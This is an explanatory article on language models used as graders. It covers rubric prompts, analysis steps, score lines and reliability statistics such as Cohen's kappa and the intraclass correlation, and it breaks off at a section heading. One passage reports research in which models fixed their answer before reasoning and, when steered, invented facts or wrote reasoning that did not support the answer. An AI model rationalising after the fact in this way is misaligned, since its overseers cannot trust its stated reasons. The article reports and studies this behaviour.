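# Graded judgements from language models: analysis steps, scoring rubrics, result lines and their reliability

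## What a graded judgement is and how its reliability is measured

A graded judgement is a score on a fixed scale for a piece of work, such as a mark for an essay or a rating for a medical answer. Since 2023, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a good deal of this grading. A language model prompted to grade text or behaviour is called a judge model. Below is a complete prompt for a judge model that grades whether a summary is faithful, meaning that it claims only what its source supports.

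> Read the source text and the summary below. Grade how faithful the summary is to the source. Work through these steps in order and write down the result of each.
>
> 1. List every factual claim in the summary.
> 2. For each claim, quote the passage in the source that bears on it, or write "none".
> 3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or absent.
> 4. For each contradicted or absent claim, decide whether it is a minor detail or would mislead a reader about the main point of the source.
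>
> Then choose one score.
>
> 5: The source supports every claim.
> 4: One minor detail is contradicted or absent. The source supports the rest.
> 3: Two or more minor details are contradicted or absent, but the main point is right.
> 2: A contradicted or absent claim would mislead a reader about the main point.
> 1: Most of the claims are contradicted or absent.
>
> End with a line in exactly this form, where n is a whole number from 1 to 5:
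>
> SCORE: n

The four numbered instructions are the analysis steps, a fixed sequence of checks that come before the score. An integer scale follows, with a level description beside each integer. The rubric consists of the scale, its level descriptions and the single criterion they apply to (faithfulness). The last line is the result line. A program can search the output for "SCORE:" and read the number after it, without anyone having to read the rest.

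Suppose a news report says that a town council voted seven to four to close a library in March, and the summary reads, "The council voted unanimously to close the library in March." Steps 1 to 3 give three claims, one of them contradicted. Step 4 is harder because graders can disagree about how much the error matters. A grader who takes the closure to be the main point will call the vote count a minor detail and give a 4, while one who thinks the story is about a divided council will give a 2. Both have followed the prompt, but their scores differ by two points on a five-point scale.

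### Where the parts come from

Rubrics come from schools. The education professor James Popham traces their history in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), an article for ASCD, an American association of educators. The word comes from the Latin for red, because monks began each section of a copied book with a large red letter. Around the 1970s, specialists who scored students' compositions started using it for their scoring rules. Popham says a rubric consists of evaluative criteria, a separate description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy. The strategy is holistic if the scorer makes one overall judgement and analytic if the scorer marks each criterion separately.

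Popham also had complaints about rubrics that apply fairly well to prompts. Many published rubrics described their top level as, more or less, a superior response, which gives a scorer no guidance. More detailed rules made two scorers more likely to agree, but Popham still advised keeping rubrics to a page or two because busy teachers would ignore anything longer. That reason mostly doesn't apply when the scorer is a language model.

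Researchers began using language models as graders in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tried to explain why people strongly preferred some chatbots to the raw models they were built on, even though the two scored about the same on standard multiple-choice tests. The team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with a follow-up to each, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, grade the answers. When both picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. That result did much to make the method respectable, though the figures drop to 66% and 63% with ties included. G-Eval, another method from 2023, had the model work through analysis steps before scoring, as the prompt above does.

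Such prompts are now used in many settings. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) applied one rubric-grading framework to college chemistry exams and to the reports of AI research agents, and also used rubric scores as the reward signal for training a model. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) describe a year of using judge models on children's writing at their assessment company, No More Marking. Judge models also score parts of *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND released a tool for stress-testing judges. It tests a model and a rubric as one unit, which seems right because earlier test results may no longer hold when either one changes.

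### Scoring one item or choosing between two

The faithfulness prompt uses pointwise grading, in which the judge model scores one item at a time. In pairwise grading, the model compares two items and picks the better one or marks a tie. Zheng and colleagues tried both, along with a variant that adds a reference answer to the prompt.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from 45 for ten summaries to 4,950 for a hundred, while pointwise grading needs one call per summary. A pairwise verdict also doesn't measure how good either summary is, so the winner can still be mostly invented. However, a pointwise judge may give two summaries a 4 when a direct comparison would have found one better. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than relative preferences when the judge model changes.

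Pointwise scores convert easily into pairwise verdicts, since the item with the higher score wins. Zheng and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and compared the results with its direct pairwise verdicts. The two matched 97% of the time when neither was a tie, but only 70% of the time when ties were included. Most of the mismatches therefore involved a tie, a category that included cases where the pairwise verdict changed with the order of the answers.

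### Repeatability, human agreement, validity and calibration

People use "reliable" for several properties of a judge that can come apart.

Repeatability is how consistently the same judge model gives the same item the same score when run again. If ten runs of the faithfulness prompt on the library summary all give a 4, repeatability on that item is perfect; if six give a 4 and four give a 2, it is poor. A simple measure over many items is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes between identical runs. Turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words does not guarantee repeatability. *MÖVE* did this and also fixed the random seed, but its scores still varied between runs.

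Human agreement is how closely a judge model's scores match those of human graders. If a fact-checker and the judge model grade the same 100 summaries and give identical scores to 70, raw agreement is 70%. This figure means little unless we also know how often humans agree with each other. On creative writing, Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two people choose the same essay from a pair about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges match people 82% to 83% of the time. The AI judges are therefore close to the human rate, although their agreement would look mediocre against a standard of 100%.

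Validity is whether a score measures the quality its user wants to know about. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will agree on every score, but the scores are a poor measure of how well a child writes. Similarly, under the faithfulness prompt, a summary that leaves out the most important finding in its source can still earn a 5, because all four steps check for unsupported claims and none checks for omissions. That 5 may be a valid measure of faithfulness, but it isn't a valid measure of the summary's overall quality.

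Calibration is how well a score matches the actual quality of the work, or a stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. If a judge model gives a hundred verdicts at 90% confidence, about ninety should be right. Similarly, if a rubric defines a 5 as a summary with no unsupported claims, but a hand check finds such claims in thirty of a hundred summaries scored 5, the judge's scores don't match the rubric. A later section gives the formulas, along with the evidence on what scores predict.

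Of these properties, repeatability is the easiest to have without the others. Imagine a broken judge that ends every reply with "SCORE: 4". Its flip rate is zero, but it gives the same score to flawless summaries and fabricated ones. Its raw agreement with a human grader equals the share of 4s the human gives, perhaps 40%. Real judges can come close to this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judge models, describes judges that it calls highly reproducible but not valid. Their agreement with themselves exceeds 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they have a severe position bias, meaning that their choice depends heavily on which answer comes first.

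Measurement theory, which developed in psychology and education, distinguishes random error from systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error makes results vary when someone repeats the same procedure and is a problem of reliability, while systematic error pushes results in one direction and is a problem of validity. Averaging ten runs of the faithfulness prompt reduces the random error, but if the judge model scores fluent summaries too highly, their average scores will be just as inflated.

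Checking repeatability early still makes sense, because a score that is mostly noise cannot track what it is meant to measure. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure that first tests whether the judge is consistent, which needs no human labels, and compares it with people only if it passes.

Validity is harder to test, because human agreement does not settle it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit does not affect the relevant quality, and changes its verdict when a small edit does. For the library summary, rewording "voted unanimously to close" as "was unanimous in voting to close" should not change the score. Changing "unanimously" to "by seven votes to four" should raise it. Judges that did well on the first condition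 averaged 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responsiveness to real changes. Most tests of judge models check for verdicts that change when they shouldn't, and a judge that ignores the substance will pass those easily.

Chen and colleagues also built predictors that used only the surface form of the answers. These reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels across five public datasets, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge can therefore agree with humans fairly often without considering the content. Terms also vary between papers, so it helps to check how each paper defines them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, "judgment validity" covers accuracy and two statistics of agreement and rank, which are evidence of agreement with labels under the definitions above.

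### Agreement beyond chance: Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement has a known weakness. Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, even if neither reads the answers. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. As McHugh recounts in a guide for medical researchers, Cohen's worry was that graders who are unsure will guess, and that some of their guesses will coincide. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

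$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned passes at random at its own overall pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that always writes "SCORE: 4" has a kappa of exactly 0, regardless of its raw agreement.

Now take two graders who each pass 90 of 100 answers:

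| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Grader A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 82 + 2 = 84 answers, so $p_o$ = 0.84. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so $p_e$ = 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, because 84% agreement is barely better than the 82% expected by chance. If the graders had each passed 50 answers and agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68.

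*Reliability without Validity* found that on MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.2 percentage points below raw agreement for all 21 models. With a gap of that size, a judge with 80% raw agreement would have a kappa of roughly 0.39 to 0.46.

McHugh disputes this correction, arguing that $p_e$ is the right baseline only if graders guess on every item, independently of each other, at rates that match their overall totals, and that real graders don't do this. In one laboratory study that McHugh cites, people and a machine agreed on 94.2% of samples, but kappa was only 0.555. McHugh concludes that kappa alone is not enough to judge whether the machine was good enough to use, and advises researchers to report raw agreement next to it.

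Some researchers now leave kappa out where one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does so for validation sets that are lopsided by design, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK sets chance agreement at one half when there are two labels, while AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that falls as the labels become more lopsided. For the hundred answers in the table above, kappa is 0.11, PABAK is 0.68 and AC1 is about 0.80.

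Which figure to use depends on what the grades are for. If the graders are there to catch bad answers, the low figure is the better measure, because they agreed on only 2 of the 18 answers that at least one of them failed. If failures are rare and do little harm, the 84% figure may be enough. Readers can choose between the two if a paper prints the whole table.

On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. The common quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

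### Items, graders and noise: the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, many researchers prefer the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the graders or noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use it to compare judge models with people, and start from a two-way model of where a score comes from:

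$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The score that grader $j$ gives to item $i$ is the overall average $\mu$, plus an item effect $\alpha_i$ (this summary is more faithful than most), plus a grader effect $\beta_j$ (this grader is generous), plus a residual $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for everything else, including noise and any tendency of this grader to score this particular item high or low. The ICC for a single grader is the variance of the item effect divided by the sum of the item, grader and residual variances. If all graders agree on the score of every item, and the items differ, the grader and residual variances are zero and the ICC is 1.

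An ordinary correlation does not detect the grader effect. Suppose grader A gives four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and grader B, who is always one point too generous, gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Pearson's correlation measures each score from that grader's own average, which removes B's extra point. The result is a perfect 1, although the two graders never gave the same summary the same score. If a summary needs at least a 4 to be published, A passes one and B passes two.

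*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) distinguishes two forms of ICC. The consistency form ignores the grader effect, a constant difference between the graders' scores, so A and B again get 1. The absolute-agreement form counts that difference as error and gives them 0.77. Readers need to know which form a paper used to interpret the ICC it reports.

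Even an ICC of 0.77 may seem high for two graders who never give the same score. Koo and Li suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, which would make the reliability of A and B "good". The value is this high because an ICC compares disagreement with the spread of the items, and these four summaries range from terrible to nearly perfect. If A instead scored four summaries 3, 3, 4 and 4, and B scored them 4, 4, 5 and 5, B would still be one point higher each time, but the ICC would drop to 0.40. Koo and Li therefore recommend using at least 30 varied items and at least three graders. They also recommend applying their labels to the confidence interval instead of the single estimate.

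The effect of spread matters especially for summaries. Li and colleagues compared the average scores of six judge models with those of twelve people on SummEval, a collection of graded summaries. The two averages differed by half a point per summary on a 0 to 5 scale, and their correlation was fairly high, but the ICC was 0.58. When most items have similar scores, a half-point error is large relative to the differences the scores are meant to detect.

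An ICC can describe either one grader or the average of several. Averaging cancels part of the noise, so if the ICC for a single grader is 0.50, the ICC for the mean of five is about 0.83. The single-grader figure is the relevant one for anyone who plans to run one judge model once.

Rank correlation is suitable when only the order matters, as when a developer wants to know which of ten systems writes the most faithful summaries. Spearman's version replaces each grader's scores with ranks and correlates the ranks, so the result is not affected if one grader is consistently more generous. But a high rank correlation does not show that the scores are accurate enough to use with a pass mark. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reference labels on 100 chatbot conversations, the rank correlation of the overall scores was a strong 0.81. The model still scored too high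 by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on the four criteria with ordered levels it matched the reference level exactly only 38% to 58% of the time.

Comparing rank correlation with agreement on the scores themselves helps to show what is wrong with a judge. If judges rank answers alike but use the scale differently, the correlation is high and the agreement is low, and a simple rescaling fixes most of the problem. *MÖVE* had three judge models score the same 200 samples, then computed Spearman's correlation and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The two figures were nearly identical, even on the metrics with poor agreement, one of which had an alpha of 0.42. On those metrics the judges disagreed about which answers were better, which rescaling cannot fix.

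## Analysis steps required before the score

The faithfulness prompt requires four written steps before the score. The order matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the judge has already listed the three claims about the library, quoted the seven-to-four vote and marked "unanimously" as contradicted, it can use all of that when it picks a score. If the score comes first, the analysis can't change it and can only justify it. For this reason, *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), which had a model rate the truth of statements from 0 to 100, tried a prompt that forbade any score before a thorough analysis.

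Whether a model writes its reasons before or after the score can change the score considerably. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times each. With one output format, a version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, even though the reasons were similar. A newer version of GPT-4 averaged nearly the same in both orders (7.54 and 7.69). The study had no human scores, so we can't tell from it whether the harsher grades were better.

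Analysing before rating does not always improve agreement with human ratings. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate the summaries in SummEval under several output formats. For coherence, the correlation with human ratings was 0.34 when the model could write only a number, 0.56 when it rated and then explained, and 0.64 when it analysed and then rated. For relevance, rating first did better (0.51 against 0.44), and Chiang and Lee found no format clearly best overall.

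It is odd that explaining the rating afterwards helped, since the explanation comes too late to change the number. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating tends to pick one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. If so, part of the benefit comes from the request for an explanation rather than from the explanation itself.

Requiring analysis before the score doesn't always improve agreement with human annotators. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a judge model to grade hundreds of thousands of text continuations from 0 to 2. Asking for the score first gave better agreement and cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. This may be because a three-level grade needs little analysis, but the study didn't test that explanation.

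### G-Eval and later tests of its steps

Analysis steps became a standard part of grading prompts through G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, developed at Microsoft. The prompt starts with a description of the task, such as rating a summary of a news article, and a criterion with its definition, such as coherence from 1 to 5. The researchers then add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model write the steps itself. For coherence it wrote three:

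1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check that it covers those points in a clear and logical order.
3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

These steps go into the prompt for every summary, followed by the article, the summary and a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)". The model fills in a number. G-Eval then averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A later section gives the formula.

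With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings across SummEval's four qualities, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method. The steps contributed little, since the correlation without them was 0.500. G-Eval's steps are additional instructions, and its form has no space for the judge to write about the particular summary. The steps in the faithfulness prompt, by contrast, produce a list, some quotations and a set of marks, which the model can use when it writes the score.

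Later tests of G-Eval's steps had mixed results. When Chiang and Lee repeated the method with ChatGPT, the steps raised the correlation for coherence from 0.34 to 0.45 and raised it somewhat for consistency and relevance, but lowered it for fluency from 0.36 to 0.32. On a set of chatbot conversations, the steps made no significant difference for three qualities and hurt results for the fourth, whether a reply stuck to the facts provided. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) also found no benefit from adding such steps to a prompt with carefully tuned criteria, as the average correlation was 0.523 either way.

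### Removing or loosening the steps

More recent studies have removed the written analysis from judges that normally produce it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a consistency test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and the main measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set, where the differences are subtle.

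The judges in SAGE normally write an explanation before giving a verdict. When asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B became 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation more, but their figures make this less clear. With explanations, Qwen3-30B contradicted itself on 41% of the hard pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 47%, so the supposedly weaker judge was more consistent. DeepSeek-V3's much larger size may have protected it from the effect of removing explanations, but it also had less consistency to lose. SAGE also measures whether verdicts are stable, not whether they are correct.

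In another SAGE experiment, the researchers had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%, and a measure of illogical rankings (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) fell by 11.0%. Without the fixed rubric, the judge's criteria apparently change depending on which two answers it is comparing.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested a different kind of analysis. The Qwen 3 models can run with or without "thinking", meaning free-form reasoning that the model writes before its reply. The team tried three small versions on RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better of two answers, and compared thinking with several additions to the prompt. These are the results for the largest version, with 4 billion parameters:

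| Setup | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Computation relative to plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation, while the seven examples raised it by 4.5 points for eight times the computation. The exception is safety, where the rubric beat thinking by almost eight points, and by 13 points in the version with 1.7 billion parameters. The safety rubrics define what a correct refusal contains and penalise refusals of harmless requests. Reasoning longer doesn't let a judge work out a policy that the prompt doesn't state. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below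 50% on safety with either aid, which is worse than guessing.

Reasoning probably helps less as models improve. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen 3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks and found less room for improvement in the larger judges, which were already more accurate without reasoning.

Thinking made almost no difference in *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026). Its 3,808 tasks require an AI agent to call software tools with the right inputs in the right order. Judges grade four aspects of the agent's plan as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a one-sentence justification for each, and the study compares these grades with those from a program given the correct plan. Turning thinking on or off changed the judge QwQ-32B's agreement with the program by at most 0.3 percentage points in each of 24 comparisons.

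The structure of the prompt mattered more. The standard prompt has a rubric for each of the four aspects. When the team replaced it with a free-form prompt, agreement fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when Qwen3-32B graded plans by Llama-3.3-70B. When QwQ-32B graded a much smaller model, agreement fell by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but rose by 0.8 on hard ones. The two prompts also differed in output format, so the missing rubric may not explain the entire loss.

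Thinking added 19 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions and nothing here, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model more or less has to solve a maths problem to judge an answer to it, whereas checking a tool call mostly involves matching names and inputs against a list. Model size may also explain the difference, since QwQ-32B is eight times the size of the largest judge in the Qwen 3 study. Neither study separates the two explanations.

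### Quoted evidence for every decision

Some designs also require the judge to quote evidence for each decision. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such design, RULERS, which has three phases and is built for tasks that already have a human-written rubric and human scores.

First, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about what counts as evidence for each item. The model might well write a different checklist if asked again, so the researchers keep the first one unchanged and use it for every essay. They store it with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.

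In the second phase, a program splits the essay into numbered units such as sentences. The judge gives each checklist item a 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence follows the rule for that item. The judge doesn't choose the score for a trait such as organisation. The program computes it from the decisions $d_j$ on the trait's $n$ checklist items:

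$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j d_j}{2n}$$

If a trait has five items and the judge gives them 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, then $\mu$ is 6/10. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The third phase adjusts for judges that are harsher or more lenient than people. The researchers use 200 essays with human scores to fit a regression from the trait scores to the human scores, then rescale the results so that their distribution matches the human one. They fix this conversion before grading anything new.

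RULERS reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores on ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Asking the same model for a single score gave 0.46, and the best competing method gave 0.56. RULERS also led on most other combinations of model and dataset. It lost on one set of summaries when the judge was a Llama model. In the worse case, it reached 0.21, while a simpler checklist method reached 0.26.

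The comparison is not quite fair, because the competing methods did not use the 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues therefore gave single-score grading the same final adjustment. Its kappa on the essays rose to 0.54, still well below 0.71, so most of the advantage on the essays comes from the earlier phases. On the summaries, single-score grading was only slightly behind, at 0.37 against 0.40, and it scored higher when 100 human scores were used instead of 200.

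The effect of the quotations themselves is less certain. Without the evidence requirement, kappa fell on all four datasets, including from 0.71 to 0.68 on the essays and from 0.61 to 0.56 on descriptions generated from structured data. These drops are about as large as their statistical uncertainty. Freezing the checklist made a slightly larger difference.

Quotations are also useful because anyone can check them. In the faithfulness prompt, a text search would show whether the passage quoted in step 2 appears in the source. It wouldn't show whether the passage supports the claim, and confirming an answer of "none" would require reading the whole source.

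### Whether the analysis determines the score

A judge can write a sensible analysis and still base its score on something else. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small judge models for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They showed each judge two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as coming from a language model and the other from an older type of program. The labels shouldn't matter, since the content is the same. After the judge gave its verdict, the researchers told it the labels were the wrong way round and asked again.

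With a plain prompt, the judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped (76% to 82%). The output format still put the verdict before the explanation, so the judges could not assess those criteria in writing first. Verdicts changed only 5% to 22% of the time when the judges first wrote notes with quotations on each criterion. The researchers locked these notes, and the judges then scored the summaries from the notes alone.

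Some of that stability is built in, because a judge that must work from locked notes has little scope to respond to a new label. Limiting that response is also the purpose of locking the notes. The study had no confidence intervals and used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current judges.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows more directly that earlier answers affect later scores. Judge models rated explanations of why a request had been denied. One prompt asked them, among other things, whether following the explanation would get the request approved, and then how good the explanation was. One judge's quality ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones with an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked the same judge about quality alone, the figure dropped to 0.89, so working out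 the practical question first had improved its ratings.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a similar dependence by accident. The researchers wanted to know whether a judge had seriously considered other verdicts, so they looked at the probabilities of the alternatives at the moment it wrote its verdict. This told them nothing useful. The required format put the reasoning first, and by the time the judge reached the verdict, its own prose had already settled the matter. (The same effect narrows the spread of possible scores, which is a problem for probability-weighted scoring.)

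A score at the end usually follows from the text before it, but the model may have settled on an answer before writing any of that text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple classifier could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before the reasoning began. The researchers could also change the answer by altering those activations. When they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support that answer, or wrote reasoning from which the answer didn't follow. The study used ordinary questions rather than grading tasks, but models might behave the same way when grading.

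Judge models may also contain information that their verdicts don't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) applied classifiers of this sort to 50 judge models. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the judges' written verdicts matched the reference preference 62% of the time, while the classifiers matched it 84% of the time. On the harder JudgeBench, the difference was only two percentage points.

The surest way to make the analysis determine the score is to compute the score from it, as RULERS does for its traits. The faithfulness prompt could do the same, because its level descriptions depend only on how many claims are contradicted or absent and how serious each one is. The judge has written all of this down by the end of step 4, so a program could count the marks and assign the level. The judge could still be wrong about whether the vote count is a minor detail, but it could no longer write "would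 mislead a reader" and then give a 4.

### Steps in the prompt and hidden reasoning

Many current models reason before they reply, and users often see only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. Such a model may analyse an item at length even when the prompt asks only for a score. The early experiments on output order used models without hidden reasoning, so their results may not apply to these models.

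The amount of hidden reasoning varies widely between models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models with thinking on and off, and the average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per call for a Claude model to 2,639 for a Qwen model. The models agreed with each other on moral verdicts about equally in both modes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 and 0.79). On the 21 scenarios where they disagreed most, thinking raised alpha from 0.08 to 0.23, but that result was not firm after correction for multiple tests. In SAGE, a higher reasoning setting made the judge gpt-oss-120b more consistent, though Feng and colleagues call the improvement minor.

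Generic steps such as "read the text carefully and compare it with the source" are therefore probably not worth including for a model that reasons anyway. They added little even to GPT-4 in 2023. Specific steps may still be worth including because they settle decisions that the model would otherwise make itself, and might make differently each time. The safety rubrics in the Qwen 3 study are one example. AgentJudgeBench is another, because the structured prompt helped QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on easy and medium tasks. However, the evidence is thin, and the reversal on hard tasks is a reason to test the steps on the actual material.

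Hidden reasoning also weakens one of the original arguments for visible steps. A model can work through the whole task and settle on a 4 in its hidden reasoning before it writes the list of claims that the prompt asked for, so a list that appears before the score may still have been written after the decision. Splitting the work into separate calls reduces this risk. If the first call asks only for claims and quotations and doesn't mention a score, the model has no score to justify. A second call or a program can then do the grading.

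## The integer scale and the description of each level

After the analysis, the judge writes "SCORE:" and then a number, which the model generates like any other token. It gives each possible next token a probability, and at this point nearly all the probability goes to the numbers on the scale. The digit 4 means "one minor detail is wrong" only because the level description defines it that way. Without a description, the model has only the meanings it learned for such numbers in training, presumably from star ratings, school marks and similar text.

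Suppose the faithfulness prompt had no level descriptions and only asked for a score from 1 to 10. The library summary makes three claims, and one of them, that the vote was unanimous, is false. One judge might give it an 8 because the rest is right, and another might give it a 5 because the error is serious. Nobody could say which score was wrong, because the prompt doesn't define either number.

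On the described scale from 1 to 5, three scores are clearly wrong for this summary. A 5 allows no errors, a 3 requires at least two, and a 1 requires most of the claims to be wrong. The prompt writer can settle the choice between a 4 and a 2 by adding a sentence on what counts as a minor detail.

### Whether judges follow the descriptions

A judge model might score answers by the usual convention that higher numbers are better, regardless of the descriptions. To test this, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers but kept the wording in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 1 to any answer that used to get a 5. They converted each reversed score $s$ back to the normal scale ($6 - s$ on a five-point scale) and counted how often it matched the original score. They also ran the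 normal prompt twice, because a judge's scores can vary between runs.

These are the results for four of the seven judges on SummEval, the collection of graded summaries:

| Judge | Same score when the normal prompt runs twice (%) | Same score after reversal (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 82 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81 | 78 | 3 |

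Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and by more than two points in 30 of them. Most scores therefore follow the descriptions, but some follow the digits. Agreement fell by 17 points for Gemma-4-31B, even though it is the most repeatable judge in the table.

For six of the seven judges, reversal had the least effect on consistency, which is whether the source supports the summary. It had more effect on coherence and relevance, where the judge has less to check against. This is mildly reassuring for the faithfulness prompt, although GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Averaging the normal and reversed scores brought judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but it requires scoring each summary twice and never raised the rank correlation by more than 0.04.

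The same research group also tested scales with no level descriptions. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 13 numeric ranges, some deliberately odd. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of its scores were 7.0. That converts to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, so many answers lost 20 points because the model tended to give a round number.

The researchers then added a sentence that reserved the maximum for a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum for a completely incorrect one. On maths problems, this cut the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0 to 5 scale from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. "Fully correct" is a clearer standard for a maths answer than for a piece of advice. Listing the permitted numbers without defining them helped less, with shares of 25.4%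 on maths problems and 93.7% on open-ended requests.

Nobody would choose a range like 6.2 to 7.2, so these figures exaggerate the problem. Some evidence also comes from ordinary essay marking. When *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) replaced a detailed essay rubric with a generic one, the weighted kappa between Llama 4's scores and human scores fell from 0.638 to 0.561 on one set of essays.

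However, more precise wording doesn't always bring a judge's scores closer to people's. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judge models agree more with each other but not with humans. Judges can apply a clear description consistently even when it describes the wrong thing. Brief examples can help, as *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found for the criteria covered in a later section.

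### How wide the scale should be

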